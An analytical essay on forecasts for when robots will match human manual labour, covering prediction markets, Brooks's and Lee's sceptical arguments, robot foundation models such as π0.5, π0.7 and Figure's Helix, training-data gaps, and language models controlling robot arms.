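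Both questions leave room for argument about how they should resolve. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the main influences on its forecast, and says it makes "yes" more likely. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question decides the outcome at their discretion. The price there also depends on how much money traders have left. One trader said they would buy at up to 70% if they had unlimited funds, and another was still confident but had run out of capital.

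Forecasts can depend heavily on the standard a robot must meet. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave an 80% chance that a robot would pass the "Coffee Test" before 2030. To pass this test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. In September, traders in another Manifold market gave a 24% chance of a competent robot cook by the same date. That market requires at least twenty dishes, three kitchens the robot has never seen, and a failure rate of no more than 1%. The two markets had only 14 and 12 traders, but it makes sense that the harder task received the lower probability.

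Metaculus and Manifold can disagree even when their questions sound the same. In October 2025, the median forecast from 53 people on Metaculus was that a "reliable and general household robot" would arrive in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. That implies less than an even chance before 2030, while the chance on Manifold was slightly above even a month later. On Metaculus in the same month, 161 people expected Tesla's robots to go on sale to US consumers in May 2029, about a year and a half after the end-of-2027 target that Fortune attributes to Musk.

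Sales forecasts offer a rough check on this optimism. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for household work before 2031. Bank of America, according to Fortune, expects yearly shipments of all humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate, they will total about 2.4 million over those five years, which is fewer than the Metaculus forecasters expected for household work alone.

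### What surveys of experts add

Large surveys of AI researchers are of limited help because most of their headline questions either combine physical work with other work or leave it out. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. They gave even odds that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions.

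A more recent survey covers AI but not robots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100, and if so, expected it in 2050. Together with the Metaculus date for the small house, this forecast implies that robots would build houses 18 years before AI mastered office work, the reverse of the order Amodei expects.

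The panel's very high bar may explain some of this, and the experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reports that in 2020 and 2021 a panel of experts estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. That points to 2030 or 2031, close to Levine's date. But the essay describes the measure as confusing, and the figure is ambiguous. It could mean a robot that does about half of the dishwashing in every home, or one that does all of it in about half of homes.

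## The case for decades

Rodney Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with roughly human upper bodies, many of them to factories. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and at a lower price, within decades. He also has a stake in the question, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why the company makes them if humanoids will take over most jobs in two years.

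Brooks makes two independent arguments, one about touch and one about how long technologies take to spread.

### Touch and dexterity

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, fumbling and failing to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, even though she could still see everything and feel the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip, and some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip.

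Many robot companies hope that robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of data, as AI systems learned to transcribe speech, label images and write. Brooks answers that in all three cases engineers already had a way to record what mattered. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. These methods build on the work of telephone engineers, who had learned which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

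Brooks's argument has four premises. Human-level dexterity needs touch, a robot can learn to use touch only from data that includes it, video doesn't include it, and the leading companies rely on video. He based the last premise on announcements by Figure and Tesla that they would train robots on video of people at work. If all four premises hold, more video won't give these robots human-level dexterity.

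Hands are a separate problem. The most common robot hand is still the gripper with two parallel fingers, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry. In his January 2026 review of his own predictions, he says suction grippers have improved a lot over eight years and jointed hands very little.

### Precise work without touch

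The best evidence against the touch argument comes from tests set by Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI. Brooks cited the tests in his essay. Physical Intelligence's robots later completed most of them, including turning a key in a lock, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan, using two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that a wrist camera lets the robot see forces indirectly, because bread visibly squashes when a knife presses on it. He cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

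Most of the tasks took less than nine hours of new training data each, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). This counts against Brooks's claim, made in reply to a reader, that current approaches would not learn such tasks at all, rather than just learn them slowly. But these robots learned from people steering them, whereas Figure and Tesla were relying on videos of human hands. Figure's later test in 30 homes suggests that recordings of people also help, at least with towels and beds.

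Part of the argument still holds, since touch may matter more for speed than for whether a task is possible. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and that robots lacing shoes were four to five times slower. The woman with numb fingertips was slowed by a similar amount, though robots are also slow for reasons other than touch.

Cameras also don't help much when a robot has to work by touch. People can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking, but when Scientific American asked how a robot would find keys in a pocket, Holson said nobody knew yet. Other tasks were hard because of the gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a tool. In August 2026, humanoids at a sporting event broke sprint records but still struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot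 Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026).

A workplace can remove some of these difficulties. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and it claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors are easy to reach and the robots do the same job all day, whereas a repairer's jobs vary and can involve feeling for a loose plug behind a washing machine.

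Even if dexterity requires touch, we can't infer from that how long robots will take to get it. 1X has already given NEO hands that sense touch. At MIT, researchers have attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person can work with it and record what its fingers sense. In *‘The question is really just how long it will take’*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed the founder of a company that develops touch for robots at an industry meeting. She said that much remains to be done, though she has a commercial interest in stressing the gap because she hopes to sell the technology to close it.

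Brooks bases his dates on a general rule about robotics, under which the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, although he says it may improve markedly. He also predicts that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. These dates alone would put him only a few years behind the middle camp. His estimate of "decades" also depends on his argument about how technologies spread.

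### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separated four processes that he thinks forecasters confuse.

| Process | How long it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid lab demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, dominant in image labelling from 2012 |
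| Hype | No figure, but very fast | "AI agents": absent from San Francisco bus adverts in mid-2025, on almost all the AI adverts a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping an economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Brooks says that once a technology works in the lab, people often rush to improve it, and important refinements arrive every six months. Onlookers then expect customers and factories to move as fast. The 54-day doubling that Leet and colleagues measured is a lab rate of this kind. Customers move more slowly, because some wait to see how others fare and some don't want to change how they work. Hardware also needs supply chains and customer support, and Brooks thinks making something work at scale is orders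 of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

The argument assumes that AI-controlled robots will spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had believed the same in all of his examples. That explains why someone might wrongly think the present is special, but it doesn't show whether the cycles have shortened. Brooks picked a handful of cases and did not measure a trend in cycle length.

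He did not foresee, however, that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. If humanoid shipments grew that fast from the 18,000 or so that IDC counted in 2025, makers would ship about 450,000 in 2035. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million in 2030 requires growth of about 90% a year from 2026. That is possible from such a small base, but it would be difficult for a machine with 40 or more moving joints and no established supply chain.

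Isola's idea of giving existing robots new abilities through a software update would avoid part of the delay. Brooks would still allow 20 years for the software, which looks too long because large companies adopted Claude Code only months after small ones. But few existing robots could make much use of such an update, so most of the work would need new machines, for which the slower hardware estimate is more plausible.

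The estimate also depends on when the 20 years began. Brooks says this stage starts with a solidly engineered product, yet he counts Linux from the year its development started. Rethink began delivering robots to factories in 2012, and Google announced RT-2 in 2023. Twenty years from those dates would be 2032 and 2043, and hardware is supposed to take longer than 20 years.

The 50-year figure is the least relevant to jobs, because robots could measurably affect national employment long before they reshape the economy. If robots were ready for customers today, 20 years of deployment followed by 50 years of use at scale would end in 2096. But Brooks himself expected "plenty of humanoid robots" within fifteen years, or by about 2040. He thinks they will have wheels instead of legs, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups, with different forms for different jobs, and that people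 will still call them humanoids. Such robots could still replace warehouse workers.

### When could AI do without people?

The longest forecasts often concern a much more demanding event, the arrival of self-sufficient AI. AI is *self-sufficient* when AI systems, together with the robots, mines, power plants and chip factories they run, could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed this milestone in January as a clearer one than "artificial general intelligence", whose meaning people dispute.

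*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks the milestone will more likely than not come within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of coming within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never coming. His median estimate is 50 years, or the mid-2070s.

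Replacing workers requires much less than making AI self-sufficient. If robots did 99% of the work in every mine, warehouse and power plant, and a few people did the rest, employers would need far fewer workers per tonne or parcel. But the AI would not be self-sufficient, because without those people, the first jam that no robot could clear might stop a mine permanently. Lee points out that the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. The self-sufficiency milestone excludes some human jobs that AI systems don't need, such as hairdressing, but it includes every task in a very long supply chain.

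Lee is sceptical partly because one of his own forecasts went wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough, and he suspects that reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. Brooks counts at least three people in each delivery by such robots: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can step in.

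The example shows that a working robot can spread slowly, but delivering lunch earns very little. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, noted that the incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger. Lee wasn't sure, because he suspected that routine tasks there were already automated and that the factories were short of people with rare expertise. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed production, which would make anything that helps build and staff more factories very profitable.

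They disagree most about whether AI or hardware is holding robots back. Cotra leans towards AI. If she is right, better AI could make the humanoids already being built useful, and the question would then be how fast production grows. If production doubled every year from IDC's 2025 figure, makers would build about 18 million humanoids in 2035. That might be enough, since Cotra says millions would be needed. Physical Intelligence's results with simple grippers support her view.

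Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough. He mentions the human hand's touch sensors and fine control, and he also worries about wear. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week is of little use to a business, whereas a human body heals and can work for decades. NEO was slow even when a person controlled it, which supports his view. Once a prototype has all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable copies into use. His median is 50 years, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 years for inventing the prototype and solving everything else, so his long timeline depends more on what robots can do than the Starship story suggests.

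Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her forecast assumes large gains in both general intelligence and robotics. She also allows that superhuman AI might not need ordinary robots, and could instead design tiny machines that copy themselves.

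Before any of this, Lee thinks, AI could make all the decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He believes this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse. He expects ordinary businesses to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. That could change employment enormously in the 2030s or 2040s even if self-sufficient AI arrives no sooner than his median of 50 years, so his estimate and Levine's five years are forecasts of different things.

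### What would count against the long view

Some of these arguments are about what robots will be able to do, others are only about how fast people will build and buy them, and each could be wrong for a different reason.

| Argument | Concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity needs touch | Ability | Camera-only robots that do varied fine work reliably at near-human speed, including where they cannot see |
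| Research ideas need 10 to 20 years | Ability | General dexterity that several labs can repeat by about 2030, within seven years of RT-2 |
| Deployment and economic change take decades | Adoption | Robots visible in national employment figures by the mid-2030s |
| Robot bodies are too crude and fragile | Ability and adoption | Cheap humanoids that work for years with few repairs |
| Useful robots can still spread slowly, as Starship's did | Adoption | Rapid growth in working humanoids, even ones with poor hands |
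| Too much knowledge is in people's heads | Ability | AI that gets an unfamiliar factory running from manuals and experiments |

Lee himself chose the test about humanoids with poor hands. If such robots were cheap and reliable, he said, people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Cotra would give a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She also wants someone to count the people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today, and to track how fast that number falls.

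## Whether learned skills carry over to new places and tasks

If a robot that learned to clear tables in one café can also clear them in cafés it has never entered, its maker can sell it to thousands of owners without collecting new data for each. Roboticists call this *transfer*, the use of a learned skill with objects, in places or on tasks that the training data did not include. A two-year timeline requires a lot of transfer, because no company could record separate data for every warehouse and kitchen in that time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, which means much the same thing, as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

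### From camera image to motor command

Which skills can carry over depends on how a VLA works, which is easiest to see by following one instruction through it. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) gave their robots the instruction "place the dishes in the sink" in kitchens that were new to the model. Each robot has a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and two six-jointed arms with two-fingered grippers. It has four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist.

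Like other VLAs, π0.5 began as a vision-language model, which handles images and text, and then learned from recordings of robots at work. Each moment in a recording pairs the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction with the movements the robot made next. Training adjusts the network until it gives those movements a high probability. The model thus learns to imitate what operators did in similar situations.

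In the new kitchen, the model takes in the images, the joint positions and the instruction. It first produces a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements for that step. In symbols:

$$\pi(a, s \mid o, i) = \pi(a \mid o, s)\;\pi(s \mid o, i)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $i$ is the person's instruction, $s$ is the smaller step and $a$ is the movements. The instruction $i$ does not appear in $\pi(a \mid o, s)$, so once the model has chosen "pick up the cup", the movements no longer depend on the wider chore. Planning and movement can therefore improve from different data, such as spoken coaching of the kind Levine described for planning, and examples of grasping from an arm bolted to a table for movement.

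The model outputs movements as an *action chunk*, a short sequence of targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. π0.5 sends these targets 50 times a second, each time as 18 or 19 numbers. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes π0.5's successor, in which a chunk has 50 steps, or one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a chunk based on newer images, so it can usually respond to a slipping cup in well under a second.

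A simple controller then compares each joint's position with its target and drives the motor harder the further the joint is from that target. π0.5 has no separate route planner or collision check. Once the gripper holds the cup, the model uses new images to choose the next step, such as putting it in the sink. Many of the test chores took two to five minutes, so a single instruction led to 6,000 to 15,000 sets of joint targets.

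Chatbots produce *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed list, and the first VLA, RT-2, produced movements in the same way. Its developers divided the range of each movement into small bins and gave each bin a token. This needs no new kind of output, but producing tokens one at a time is slow. The largest RT-2 produced one to three commands a second, according to Kadam and Parsa. Newer tokens compress whole chunks of movement and speed up training, but they are still slow on a working robot.

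π0.5 therefore uses compressed tokens early in training and a method called *flow matching* to run the robot. Flow matching starts with a chunk of random numbers and shifts them all, over several rounds, towards a plausible movement. To train the network for this, developers mix recorded movements with random noise and have it predict the difference between the two. Suppose the right target for one joint is 0.8 and the random starting value is 0.2. The difference is 0.6, and ten rounds of 0.06 bring the value to 0.8. π0.5 takes ten rounds and π0.7 takes five, for every number in the chunk at once. The random start also helps when there are several good ways to move. If some operators lifted cups by the handle and others by the rim, a model that predicted the average would close its gripper somewhere in between.

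Large networks are too slow for the quick corrections needed to move objects, so many designs pair slow planning with fast control, which general language models lack. π0.5 uses one network for both jobs but updates its worded description of the current step less often than its movements. Figure's first Helix model had two networks, a slower one that interprets the scene and the instruction and a faster one that issues commands 200 times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*. Its successor added a third layer for balance and whole-body movement, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

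Delays also cause problems, because a robot that waits for each new chunk of actions keeps pausing, and one that switches chunks abruptly moves jerkily. π0.7 keeps the actions already under way fixed and plans the rest to follow smoothly. Its developers trained it with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

### New homes

π0.5 was an early sign that household skills can carry over. Its training included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage came from elsewhere, such as fixed arms, lab robots and the web. Black and colleagues then tested it in three real homes that it had no data from. It put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets, with fairly consistent success. The scoring gave credit for each completed step, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%.

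A separate experiment helps explain why this worked. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different examples the same so that more locations meant more variety but not more data. Scores on four chores in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained in the test homes, so being new to a home barely lowered its scores. It could still be clumsy, as it would have been in a familiar home. Rivière and Denain note that the robot often fails on its first try, and Black and colleagues saw it struggle with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes open and close the same drawer repeatedly.

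The researchers also removed one source of data at a time. Scores fell sharply without the data from other robots. Removing the web data hardly changed overall scores, but it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing the next step. General knowledge from the web therefore seems to have helped the robot decide what to do far more than how to move. The robot did worse when GPT-4 chose the steps than in any other arrangement they compared, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is poor evidence about current models.

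Figure's September 2026 test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes used stricter scoring rules, which Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel, and the corners had to meet to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to get the pillows and both top corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth. There was no partial credit, and a trial also failed if a person stepped in for safety. Figure set these rules in advance and used one fixed version of the model for each chore in every home.

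Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials under these rules. That 56% should not be compared directly with the scores for π0.5. A robot that dealt successfully with each of 14 toys 96% of the time, with independent failures, would clear the whole floor in only about 56% of trials (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). Scoring by completed steps would give the same robot about 96%.

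The comparison with the 9% version is the most informative because Figure also kept the network design and training settings the same, changing only the earlier training on Index, its recordings of people. Unlike Helix 02, Helix 2.5 did not start from a vision-language model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Strictly speaking, it therefore isn't a VLA, and its improvement cannot have come from web text and pictures. Helix 02 had also relied on data from the places where it would later work, according to Infobae. Helix 2.5 needed no data from the 30 homes and only half as much task data overall, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

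The chores were familiar to the robot, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. In the footage that 凤凰网 describes, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, with a person handing it the basket, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video from the homes, an average of 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials. Unless Figure sped it up, the video probably leaves out many trials, and viewers cannot count the failures themselves. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would also have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Market Business News reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

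### New tasks and new bodies

In February 2026, before Figure reported these results, Rivière and Denain called transfer the main bottleneck between demonstrations and deployment. Most of the demonstrations they reviewed showed a robot doing one task in one setting after special training for it. For example, the robot that turned a key held the key at the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on that particular lock.

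They found two exceptions, laundry and tidying. A robot running a Physical Intelligence model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and robots from DYNA Robotics had folded laundry in an office lobby, a car park and a conference hall. Even for these chores, companies had not shown that a robot could handle an unfamiliar appliance, a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food.

Broad training no longer seemed to make robots worse at individual tasks. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task, but only after the researchers had trained it further on that task. A robot whose skills carried over well could skip much of that extra training.

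Two months later, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 could often do without it. The same model made espresso, built boxes and folded laundry about as well as earlier models specialised for each job, and it completed more boxes and mixed laundry per hour. It also completed some short tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones.

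π0.7 needed help with longer tasks. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the task has several stages and can take five minutes. A person could coach it through the task with spoken instructions such as "open the air fryer", without steering the arms. The researchers then trained a planner on those instructions, after which the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with the coach.

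A skill can also carry over to a different robot. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry data on light, inexpensive arms and none on a pair of larger, heavier UR5e arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with the heavy arms. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. On the light arms, operators had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped it from straight above with the heavy arms, which suited their shape better. People would presumably improve with practice, so the similar success rates apply only to first attempts. Still, the result suggests that companies could collect data on cheap arms and use it on industrial ones. Google DeepMind has moved skills between two kinds of robot arm and a humanoid with Gemini Robotics 1.5, but Kadam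 and Parsa note that its developers did not describe how the method works.

Ai and colleagues put success at often more than 90% on familiar tasks and 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish what is unfamiliar with so much training data. For instance, they had no robot recordings of the air fryer tasks, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Kadam and Parsa caution that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

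The evidence is clearly stronger than in February. Figure has tested many more homes and counted complete failures, and Physical Intelligence has begun work on unfamiliar appliances. But much of the evidence still concerns housework, and the companies that built the robots ran the main tests.

In the next few years, whether skills carry over to new places may matter more than whether they carry over to new tasks. Suppose a job consists of 200 tasks like most of Holson's, each needing up to nine hours of new data. Recording it all would take up to 1,800 hours, or about one operator's working year. If the skills carry over to new buildings, the maker pays for that year once and can sell the robot to every employer with such a job. If they don't, it has to pay again for each site. A robot that works in new buildings could therefore spread widely even if it needs new data for each new task. Its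 weak points would be reliability and emergencies that nobody thought to record.

To meet Wang's 80% yardstick, Helix 2.5 would have to succeed more often and handle whatever people ask for, rather than only Figure's three chores. Raising the success rate to 80% looks like the easier of the two.

### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had recorded robot movements on that scale. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated the gap at about 100,000 years of data.

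His comparison starts with how long a person would take to read the text that a large language model learns from. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly the scale of the text behind a large language model. π0, the 2024 predecessor of π0.5, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over one year, so the reading time is about 88,000 times as long.

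| Data | Hours | Years, if played without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots in homes, for π0.5 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Robot data for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Robot data for LingBot-VLA, an open model from 2026 | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi's trajectories (records of movement) | 100,000 | 11 |
| One year of Index at its September 2026 rate | 18.4 million | 2,100 |
| Goldberg's gap | 876 million | 100,000 |

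The data gap means that robots cannot follow the path of language models exactly, but it doesn't tell us how much data robots need. If 10,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours of teleoperation a year, they would need about 44 years to close the gap. That calculation treats an hour of robot movement as equivalent to an hour of reading, and there is no good reason to think it is. An hour of video and joint positions contains far more numbers than an hour of reading, though many of them repeat. A VLA also inherits much of what its vision-language model learned from the web, so it doesn't have to learn from robot data what a cup is.

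Figure records people instead of robots to get more training data. It first tried to buy data, but according to its *Introducing Index*, no vendor could supply enough of the right quality and variety, so it built a phone app to collect its own. Леви reports that more than 86,000 active participants a week use the app or wearable cameras, producing about 35 minutes of new video every second. That is 50,400 hours a day, or a little over half an hour per participant, which is believable. At that rate, Figure would need less than five hours to collect as much data as π0 had, but 48 years to fill Goldberg's gap, so even this effort is small compared with the text used for language models.

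An hour of human video is less useful than an hour of robot data, because it doesn't include motor commands and human hands differ from robot hands. Brooks would add that it doesn't include touch. Even so, the rise from 9% to 56% is good evidence that some of the experience carries over. In an earlier project, a Figure robot learned from human video alone to find its way through cluttered rooms, as Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports.

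Simulation can produce data even faster. Kadam and Parsa list 780,000 simulated trajectories for NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 and 7.2 million for Qwen-VLA, a model for both handling objects and navigating. Simulated practice helped train the balance layer of Helix 02. Rivière and Denain consider simulation more reliable for moving around than for handling things, because a robot crossing a room has no contact forces to manage and can be ten centimetres off without harm. Towels, cables and sticky drawers are harder to simulate well, and handling such things makes up much of the work that robots still can't do.

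The remaining option is to let robots collect data as they work, which is Levine's flywheel. If Figure's first 1,000 Figure 03 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would need 120 years to fill the gap. The roughly 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 could fill it in less than seven years if they all worked those hours and shared their data, and a million robots could do it in about six weeks. But the robots must be useful before anyone deploys that many.

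Recordings of a robot's failures can also be useful for training. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, then asked the trained model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Adding poorer recordings of laundry folding improved the model when these labels were used, but could make it worse when they weren't.

More data of a familiar kind still helps, but variety seems to matter more. Kadam and Parsa report that LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its developers increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 got much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random fifth hurt its performance far less. The doubt about Digit's totes therefore also applies to DYNA's robots, which folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three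 months.

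## How fast general language models are learning to control robots

Robot-use agents come close to avoiding the gap in robot data, because the language model that controls the robot has not been trained on that machine or on the task.

### One command at a time

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the messages exchanged between the model and the robot in its tests. For example, if the instruction is to pick up a pair of scissors, the model receives three camera images, the position and angle of both grippers, and the amount of movement it has left. It replies with a target for one or both grippers, such as a point just above the scissors with the fingers open. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to estimate that point from the images.

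Ordinary software then checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and moves the arm. The model receives new images and the gripper's distance from the target, perhaps 20 millimetres, and picks the next target. This repeats until the robot has done the task, the model ends the attempt, or one of the budgets runs out.

Unlike a VLA, this system needs no robot recordings. The joint angles can be calculated with geometry, so the model only has to specify where the gripper should go, using its existing knowledge of scissors, tables and coordinates. This ability seems to be largely a side effect. Anthropic attributes its models' progress with robots to general scaling rather than a concerted effort to improve their robot skills. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how people began trying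 GPT-6 Astra on robots after OpenAI released it in September 2026 with impressive examples of 3D modelling.

The drawback is that these models are slow. Berman and colleagues report that general models take 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, even without extended reasoning, while π0.5 sends 50 sets of joint targets a second. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, so the models were 200 to 400 times too slow, and the researchers paused the simulation while they waited for each reply. An arm bolted to a table is much easier to start with because it won't fall over during the wait. Even so, one of the models that Leet and colleagues tested sometimes took so long that an arm overheated from holding itself up.

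### Scores on real robot arms

Leet and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far on physical robots. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a pair of robot arms. They ran some models at several settings for reasoning effort or speed, for 15 configurations in all. The six tasks, taken from a public set of robot tests called RoboDojo, were stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each configuration tried each task 20 times, for 1,800 trials of at most 40 actions each.

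A trial earned credit for the furthest stage the robot reached, even if the robot later undid its work. In the safe task, each of three objects was worth 25%, and closing the lid was worth the remaining 25%. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from video. It was also one of the models being compared, so a bias towards its own work could have affected the ranking.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The record scores from July to October 2026 fit a doubling time of 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. Leaving out any one record gives estimates between 44.3 and 61.1 days, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

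Speed and cost improved too. The best rate rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed stages an hour in 57 days, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per stage in about the same time. A different model led on each measure. Astra was the fastest but cost $4.51 per stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the cheapest but took more than four minutes per stage. Argon, which had the best score, was the slowest at 7.1 stages an hour.

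Much of the improvement came from better grasping. Two older OpenAI models closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for several of the stronger models. The bowls' sides were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held one, so the only reliable check was to lift the gripper. The stronger models did this consistently, while weaker ones often let go of a bowl they already held and tried again. Five models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, and the other four did so in at most 25%.

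In 180 trials, no model got the robot to stand up two bottles, and the robot stood up one bottle only six times. The bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach.

### What more time and better controls can do

According to Leet and colleagues, the models usually knew what to do next. Most failed trials ended because the model ran out of actions or made an error it could not reverse, such as squeezing the pen's cap so that it shot out of reach. The models should therefore score higher if they are allowed more actions.

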